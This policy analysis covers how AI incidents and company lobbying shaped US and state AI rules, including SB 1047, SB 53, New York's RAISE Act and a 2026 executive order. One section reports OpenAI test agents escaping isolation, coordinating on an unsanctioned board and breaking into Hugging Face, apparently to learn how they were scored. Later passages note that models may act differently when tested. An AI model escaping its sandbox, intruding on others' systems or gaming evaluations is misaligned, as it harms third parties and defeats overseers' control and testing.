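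Governments that already had legal powers reacted fastest. Britain's regulator opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act within about two weeks, and the European Commission followed under its own platform law later that month. In the United States, the Senate passed a bill in January that would let victims sue over such images. It needed little drafting, because the Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024, after deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The House had ignored that version. As of mid-November it had not taken up the new one either, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

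### Did Mythos cause the June 2026 order?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Mythos had not harmed anyone, but it showed what might happen. Most people learned of it from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model's reputation. Officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims, however, because the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*.

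The government reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial firms, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive about the model on April 17. By the end of April, officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing new models.

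The best direct evidence of cause is a statement by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. On May 6 he called Mythos the first of a series of such models and said it was "incumbent on us to build a system" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). He wanted companies to release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

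Other evidence suggests that Mythos was only part of the reason for the order. The order never mentions Mythos. One of two anonymous sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that officials had been working on a plan for Pentagon-led safety testing before Mythos appeared. That plan covered AI that federal, state and local governments use, so it was related to the order but not a draft of it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks, and the Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme. The Decoder also cites growing public concern and the departure of David Sacks as the White House's AI adviser as causes. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, says only that Mythos inspired the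 earlier draft "in part".

Mythos is very probably why the White House acted when it did and why the order focuses on cybersecurity. The idea of government testing was older, but the testing would probably have stayed a small programme for longer without the model.

The model does not explain why the order was so weak. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would threaten America's lead over China.

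Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, the NSA uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who may also get it before the public. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so the White House had dropped Hassett's comparison with drug approval within about two weeks.

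Mythos was no less dangerous in June than in early May, so the danger cannot explain why the plans became weaker. Concern about delaying American companies might explain it, and so might the companies' influence. Trump's remark about a blocker is consistent with both. The order may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called its voluntarism a "fiction", and a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse.

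### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

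By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems.

Of all the cases, this one came closest to what people who worry about frontier models had warned of. Bills were already drafted, and Roll Call lists three with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would make large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security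 order a shutdown. None had enough support to reach the floor, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police".

Apart from a voluntary accord in September, the federal response was mostly inquiries. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

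The break-in met much of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But the victim was a technology company, and the incident did not leave a community wondering whether to evacuate, as the Three Mile Island accident did. Congress did not begin to discuss AI safety urgently until September, and then mainly because company executives had issued warnings. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", and the summer's incidents were apparently not one for most of his colleagues.

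It is too early to say that the break-in failed to produce a law, because less than five months had passed by early December. The Take It Down Act took about 18 months, SB 243 took 12, and the 1938 drug law came about eight months after the elixir deaths.

### Why some harms produced law

For each of the two binding laws in the table, the family of an identifiable victim took part in the campaign. The women in Grok's images were also identifiable, and some spoke publicly, but the House did not vote. Mythos had no victims and led to an executive order within two months. Victims may matter more for legislation, where supporters have to persuade hundreds of people, than for an executive order, which needs one signature.

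Concern for children helps build coalitions across parties, as the state chatbot laws show. The same coalition has not been enough to pass such laws in Congress, although parents of teenagers who died have testified there too.

A simple remedy also seems to help a bill become law. Legislators could require removal within 48 hours or referral to a crisis line without deciding what makes a model safe. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, the three bills each proposed a different remedy. But a right to sue over deepfakes and a kill switch are also simple remedies, and neither has become law.

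Weak opposition explains the passage of the Take It Down Act better than that of SB 243, which trade groups were still fighting days before the final votes. The Senate's deepfake bill is a more serious problem for this hypothesis, because it stalled in the House even though no senator objected to it.

Ready proposals helped less than Kingdon's theory predicts. Several legislators had proposals ready in July 2026 but got no law passed, while Padilla started without a bill and had a law within a year of the Setzer lawsuit. A ready draft probably speeds up a law that leaders already want but does little to persuade them to support one.

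The outcomes of these six cases best fit the positions of the few people who could block each measure. Newsom accepted SB 243, Trump supported the Take It Down Act, and the June order needed nobody else's consent. After the break-in, Trump and Johnson both opposed federal rules. This explanation is nearly a tautology, since a measure cannot pass if someone with the power to stop it does so. With only six cases, other patterns would also fit nearly as well. Still, the explanation implies that a change of mind by Trump or the House leaders would probably affect federal law more than another break-in without injuries.

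### What incident counts can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news coverage. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

The number of entries is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that somebody reports each one, so the increase doesn't measure how much more harm AI did. If incidents rose by 20 percent and the chance of a report by 30 percent, entries would rise by 56 percent (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A higher chance of reporting is plausible because journalists were paying much more attention to AI in 2024. Many more people were also using AI, so harm per user could have fallen while total harm rose.

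Counts also give very different events equal weight. The millions of images that Grok produced can appear as a single entry, and so can one bad answer from a customer service bot. A rise in reports can be hard to interpret too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported break-ins within weeks of OpenAI's. Their models may have become more capable of such attacks at about the same time, but the companies may also have searched their records harder after July, or found it easier to admit to a problem after a rival had done so. A database is good evidence that a kind of harm has happened and lets investigators compare similar cases, but it is poor evidence of a trend unless reporting is compulsory and consistent.

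No widely cited study matches counts of AI incidents, or news coverage of them, to the bills that followed. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether public and media attention to AI influences how much members of Congress post about it. The study collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Members of Congress posted 22 percent more about AI than usual in weeks when public messages were one standard deviation higher, and 13 percent more when newspaper articles were. Congress had very little influence on the public.

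The public seemed to influence Congress on innovation, but Schiff found no statistically significant effect for messages about ethics, a category that included safety. Congress may still have responded to such concerns. The estimated effect was 13 percent, the same as the significant effect for newspapers, but members posted only about two messages on ethics a week, too few for a precise estimate. The share of members' AI messages that mentioned ethics also rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

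Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT appeared, and people who post about AI are not typical voters. The analysis also leaves out focusing events, so an accident that made both the public and Congress talk about AI in the same week could look like the public influencing Congress. Researchers could now run a better test using the state chatbot laws. They could compare when local newspapers covered a death with when legislators introduced, amended and passed their bills, and include the states that took no action.

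## Laws made before the harm: the dispute over evidence in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws to prevent AI disasters on a scale nobody has yet seen, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. Supporters had no victims' families who could testify about such a disaster, so they relied on forecasts, laboratory tests and expert judgement. Opponents said this was too little evidence to justify regulation.

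The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity risks. The dilemma is worse for risks that depend on future abilities, for which the report has to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

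### The case for a high standard of evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal" AI policies should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Their argument depends on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what already exists. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot prevents very little. Experts disagree about how much frontier models add to the risk of biological attacks or loss of control. Heavy duties on developers could therefore be expensive and prevent nothing, so the researchers argued that governments should first pay for better evidence.

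Early rules can indeed do harm and be hard to undo. Section 230 gained powerful defenders as companies grew up under it, and Peltzman's figures suggest that the 1962 drug law kept useful medicines from patients. A second premise, that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to act on, is weaker. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argue that nobody has past data to calibrate such forecasts. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. The 1975 estimate of the chance of a core meltdown, for example, was probably too low.

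The argument also depends on better evidence arriving in time. It largely did for cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But if a pandemic starts with an engineered virus, there might be no conclusive evidence until the pandemic is under way.

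### The case for rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented failure until it happens. Many academics who study AI have taken money from the companies or worked for them. Casper and his co-authors point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had not disclosed their commercial ties, although the group has listed such ties in later work.

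Financial ties are a reason to check research, but they do not show how much the results were biased. They can also lead a company to overstate risk rather than understate it, because it may benefit from describing its model as dangerously capable, as Anthropic arguably did with Mythos. The argument is stronger about missing information, because outsiders cannot correct for bias in results they never see.

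The paper's second claim depends on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning the release of a dangerous model. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, test them and report accidents. Casper and his co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these cost little and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the United States had adopted only one by February 2025, a government AI institute.

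A rough calculation shows what the argument requires. A rule pays for itself if

p × r × D > C

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, D is the damage and C is the rule's yearly cost. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs $20 million a year and removes 1 percent of the risk is worth having if p is above 2 percent. A strict licensing rule that costs $2 billion and removes 20 percent needs p to be above 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone unsure about the danger could support the first rule and oppose the second.

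They also show a weakness in the case for process rules. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the reporting rule would not be worth its cost even if the disaster were certain. Unless the information it produces is very valuable in itself, even an inexpensive rule is worth its cost only if disasters are very large or fairly likely, and the evidence is weakest for very large ones.

The two sides have since moved closer together. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were recommending testing before release, monitoring after release, disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The two sides still disagreed mainly over whether a government should be able to act against a developer before anyone is hurt, which had also been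 the central dispute over California's first frontier-model bill.

### SB 1047 and the requests it met

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. No accident had prompted it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, justified the bill with open letters from researchers and company employees, one of which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Expert judgement, which advocacy groups turned into a bill, best explains how AI safety reached the agenda.

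The June version covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, roughly ten times the computing behind any model at the time. Before training a model, developers would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee them. The committee made the bill stricter by adding outside audits from 2028.

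The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions. The August amendments were the most contested. Anthropic made its requests in a July 23 letter to the Assembly, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The table compares its main requests with the amended bill.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Fines before any harm | Only for lacking a safety plan, lying about it or creating an imminent risk | Only for an imminent risk |
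| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
| Safety plan | Let its quality count in judging whether a developer took "reasonable care" | Accepted |
| Penalties for perjury | Remove | Removed |
| Uniform prices for AI and computing | Remove | Removed |
| Details of safety tests | Do not demand them all before training | Required before release |
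| Checks on cloud computing customers | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours, as before |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Remove | Narrowed |

Anthropic got most of what it wanted. Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024) reports that Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes him as adding that the amendments did not meet every request. He also made changes that no developer would have sought, expanding the board that oversaw the system from five members to nine and subjecting auditors to binding rules.

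TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits one company in its headline, but others wanted many of the same changes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account from one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the removal of uniform pricing to startups as well as larger companies. It says the exemption for anyone who spends less than $10 million on further training of an existing model was meant to protect open-source developers. Wiener had already promised the Assembly committee in June, a month before Anthropic's letter, that he would keep working on enforcement and whistleblower protection.

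Company pressure best explains why the bill lost the Frontier Model Division and most of the fines that could be imposed before harm occurred. Nothing researchers learned about AI between June and August made early enforcement less necessary. But part of that pressure was relevant evidence. Anthropic told the Assembly that its own safety plan was less than a year old and that using it for one product launch had revealed many ambiguities. With practices this new, a state agency could easily have made the wrong ones compulsory. Other changes are little evidence of capture, because a rule on uniform prices, for example, had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes.

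The concessions persuaded Anthropic more than they persuaded the bill's other opponents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. But more senators voted against the bill after it was weakened. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. FastDemocracy records that the final version passed the Senate by 30 to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16.

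### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not argue that the state should wait for a disaster. He wrote that California could not afford to do so. He made three main objections:

- The bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public false confidence.
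- It ignored how people used a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI was heading.

Wiener replied that Newsom was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The first two objections are compatible if the governor wanted rules based on dangerous uses instead of large models. But a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations and did not regulate by use, so he must have found that way of selecting models acceptable in at least some laws. He may have minded it less in SB 53 because that law mostly requires disclosure, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage.

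The third objection is the only one that calls for new evidence, and Newsom acted on it. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he announced the same day that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts on such an analysis. He could have asked for it sooner. Senator Scott Wiener says in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Li was also not a neutral choice, since she had published an article against SB 1047 in August and had co-founded an AI company.

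Company pressure is a plausible cause of the veto. OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". But a governor could worry about the state's largest industry even if no company lobbied him.

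Electoral calculation is harder to test. Newsom could not run for governor again, but many people expected him to run for president, and technology donors would matter in that race. Supporters of the bill cited polls in which large majorities favoured it, which should have made signing it attractive. Several members of Congress from his own party, including Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had asked for a veto. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The record does not show which of these considerations decided the veto. The decision was Newsom's alone, since the Assembly had passed the bill with six votes fewer than an override required.

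### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom's working group published its final report in June 2025. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Bommasani was one of the main writers. The group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that outsiders evaluate models. It used the history of the tobacco industry to argue for disclosure, because cigarette companies had known more about the danger than the public did. Casper and his co-authors had used the same history to argue against demands for more proof.

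The report clearly influenced SB 53, which Wiener had introduced in January 2025. At first the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but contained no general disclosure rules. Wiener added those in July, weeks after the report came out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written in September, matches the new provisions with passages from the report. These provisions include published safety plans, a system for incident reports from both developers and the public, and attention to models that a company uses only internally. This is good evidence that commissioned expert opinion shaped the law's text, although Wiener also knew that the governor would find it hard to veto his own experts' ideas.

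The same analysis lists what the bill then lost, and gives the reason as "opposition concerns".

| Subject | Earlier in 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Not required |
| Yearly revenue at which the strictest duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can update the definitions | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
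| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The opponents were trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. The committee had already approved a stricter version by 10 votes to 0, so its members did not need these cuts to support the bill. The cuts were more likely meant to win votes on the floor or secure the governor's signature, but the analysis does not say which.

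Removing the audits is the clearest sign of company pressure, because it went against the experts' advice on independent evaluation. SB 243, the chatbot bill, lost its audit requirement in the same month. Other changes could have had a public purpose, since publishing a company's assessment of an unreleased model, for example, might help someone attack it. The final bill also omitted the legal protection for outside researchers that the experts had favoured.

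SB 53 looks much more like Anthropic's 2024 proposal than SB 1047 did. Companies write their own safety plans, and the state mainly checks whether they publish and follow them. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested, and no new regulator oversees them. The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic supplied the text, and the EU's AI Act also sets a 15-day limit for some incidents. SB 53 also leaves out what Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal", which would have made a developer with a poor safety plan share liability for a catastrophe, so a law shaped by Anthropic alone might have been stricter.

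One of the cuts limits the evidence SB 53 can produce, which is a serious gap in a law meant to collect warnings before a disaster. The June version of SB 1047 required developers to report any failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of cyber abilities, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. A regulator could answer that the test was not designed to provoke deception.

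Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The state's first summary of incident reports is due by January 1, 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the law produces useful evidence.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote a bill closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December on the condition that the legislature amend it later, a common arrangement in New York. The second column of figures shows the agreed version.

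| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
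| Oversight | Existing state agencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New evidence about AI cannot explain why the bill was weakened. In November 2025, between the two versions, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to automate most of an espionage campaign. Evidence like that should have led to a stricter bill.

Hochul's stated reason was consistency with California. Compliance costs less when two large states have the same rules, which also benefits the public if the rules are good. Consistency explains the revenue limit and the missing ban fairly well, since SB 53 had the same limit and no ban, and it also explains the lower penalty for a first violation. But it does not explain why Hochul preferred California's weaker version to the one her own legislature had passed. Technology companies and investors had lobbied hard against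 the June text, which probably influenced her choice.

Hochul may also have acted for electoral reasons. She faced re-election in 2026, and a super PAC with money from AI investors had begun a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. President Trump had also just ordered federal action against state AI laws, which made a moderate bill look safer. All these pressures pushed in the same direction at once, so the text alone cannot show which of them shaped it.

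New York's agreed version is stricter than California's law because it keeps the 72-hour deadline and adds the new office. Press reports said that Governor Hochul had first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with SB 53's wording. If so, the legislature bargained for stricter terms, and the companies got less than her first proposal would have given them.

### Why the laws count calculations and revenue

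Legislators need a simple way to decide which models and companies a law covers. Computing power is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A standard approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of calculations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 calculations. That is just under the 10^26 limit in SB 53. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that limit, 10^25, but lets regulators consider other criteria, such as the number of users.

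Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its model is dangerous. Under SB 53, a startup that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations but has less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not have to publish a safety plan. This protects small firms from fixed costs, which weakens the claim that the law exists to keep out rivals. But a well-funded startup with little revenue could train a very dangerous model under these lighter rules.

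SB 1047's sponsors made the cost of training a second condition to reassure startups, but the condition would have weakened over time. If the price of computing halved, a training run that cost $120 million would cost $60 million, and the same model would fall below the $100 million threshold without being any safer.

A fixed threshold for training calculations has the same problem when developers learn to train models more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 calculations to train would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later (10^26 ÷ 36). Developers also improve models by letting them do more calculations while answering a question, which a training threshold does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this method among the main recent sources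 of progress.

Capable models may already be falling below the limit. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. If Anthropic counted as SB 53 does, including later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, those models were not "frontier models" under California law. If it counted only the first run, their totals under the law could be higher.

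Anthropic would probably still qualify as a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million and a developer needs to train only one model above the limit to qualify. It would still need a safety plan, and its safety staff would still have whistleblower protection. However, SB 53 requires the safety plan, the risk reports published at release and the incident reports to cover only models above the limit. For other models, it merely encourages incident reports. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but one purpose of the law was to make such reports compulsory.

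Such a gap would partly support Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The Assembly committee had also warned in 2024 that a model trained with 10^25 calculations might one day be dangerous. But Newsom worried mainly about small, specialised models, while Claude models are general-purpose and come from one of the largest developers, so a limit based on revenue alone would have covered them. Casper and colleagues defended computing limits and expected mistakes to result mostly in unnecessary paperwork for some companies. The gap would weaken that defence, because a limit can also leave out capable models. Whether the law covers a model also depends on how much computing was used to train it, which the developer knows and the state may not.

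California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027 on whether to change the definitions. It could recommend a lower limit, which would cover more harmless models, or criteria based on what a model can do. One weakness of testing ability is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

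## How companies influence AI rules: lobbying, information and access

California's committee analyses list what legislators cut from SB 53 in response to "opposition concerns", but not how opponents won those cuts. A lobbyist may have threatened a campaign against the bill, or a trade association may have made a good argument in a letter. The difference matters because some industry influence improves the rules.

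Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), an early attempt to map how companies influence AI policy in the United States. They listed 15 mechanisms, most of them already known from research on other industries. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17), which means steering officials towards some problems and ways of regulating, and away from others. The next most common were advocacy aimed at legislators (13), influence through academics (10) and control over what information officials receive (9). The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation, and less about the barriers to new firms that Stigler described.

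These numbers show how many experts raised each mechanism, not how often it changes policy. None of the 17 experts spoke for the industry, so no one could describe the lobbying campaigns that failed from the industry's side. Outsiders also see public speeches more easily than private phone calls. Interviews are good for finding out which channels exist, but measuring their effect takes other evidence. The table has suggestions for what to look for in the five channels that matter most here.

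| Channel | What companies put in | What they may get | How to detect influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | Meetings, letters, draft amendments | A changed clause, or no bill | Compare dated requests with successive drafts |
| Technical information | Test results, testimony, comments | Officials who see the problem as the company does | Look for what the company left out |
| Hiring | Jobs for officials, and staff who enter government | Contacts and sympathy | Compare how officials treat future employers and other firms |
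| Research funding | Grants, data, computing power | Favourable studies, or none on awkward subjects | Compare funded and independent studies of one question |
| Advisory and standards bodies | Experts' time, draft standards | Technical rules that suit existing products | Compare members' proposals with the final text |

### What the lobbying totals measure

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published the latest review, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, in October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

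Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same three months, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Figures for the previous quarter, from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026), allow a fuller comparison.

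| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

In the table, lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia adds up to $4.4 million, but POGO's reported increase of 23 percent implies about $6.1 million for the same quarter. The totals may differ because POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms report. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure should already include those fees, so adding them counts some money twice. Both methods show rapid growth, but companies can be compared reliably only with figures from the same source.

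These sums are small by Washington's standards. Organisations reported a total of $5.33 billion in federal lobbying in 2025, so $7.5 million is about half a percent of the average quarterly total. But Public Citizen counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists (Sludge, 2026), though most of them presumably worked on other subjects too.

The totals are a poor measure of the companies' influence. They cover every subject a company lobbied on, and the reports don't break down the spending by subject or show which side the company took. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's safety, privacy and energy. The federal totals also leave out lobbying in the states, where most AI laws have passed. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York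 in July 2025, while the governor was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act.

Companies also tend to spend more on lobbying when they are in trouble. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). At the time, it was fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. If threatened companies spend the most, high spending could be associated with defeat even if each dollar helps.

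Personal calls to the president cost little, but they may be the most effective way to influence AI policy. Lennett reported that Musk, Sacks and Zuckerberg persuaded Trump overnight to cancel the signing of his AI order in May. If so, their calls would hardly have affected any lobbying total. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that donations to super PACs and to Trump's White House ballroom may also achieve more than traditional lobbying, because the White House has made most federal AI policy.

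Lobbying spending can be a poor predictor of who wins a policy dispute. In late 2025 some members of Congress wanted the annual defence bill to require chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia opposed the requirement, while Amazon and Microsoft, which usually spend much more on lobbying, supported it. Bloomberg Government reported that Congress left it out of the bill. Nvidia's chief executive had unusually good access to Trump, but the administration also had its own reasons for wanting to sell chips abroad, so the result does not prove that Nvidia's lobbying worked.

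### Who brings evidence to regulators

Critics fear that companies can use their superior knowledge of AI to overwhelm or mislead an agency. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before deciding.

The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They removed mass mailings, supplementary attachments and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. In a test on documents they had marked by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, depending on the form of the citation.

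Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers estimated how many citations each kind of commenter would include in comments of the same length. Each figure in the second column is the ratio in the first column multiplied by the estimate for businesses, about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to businesses | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
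| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
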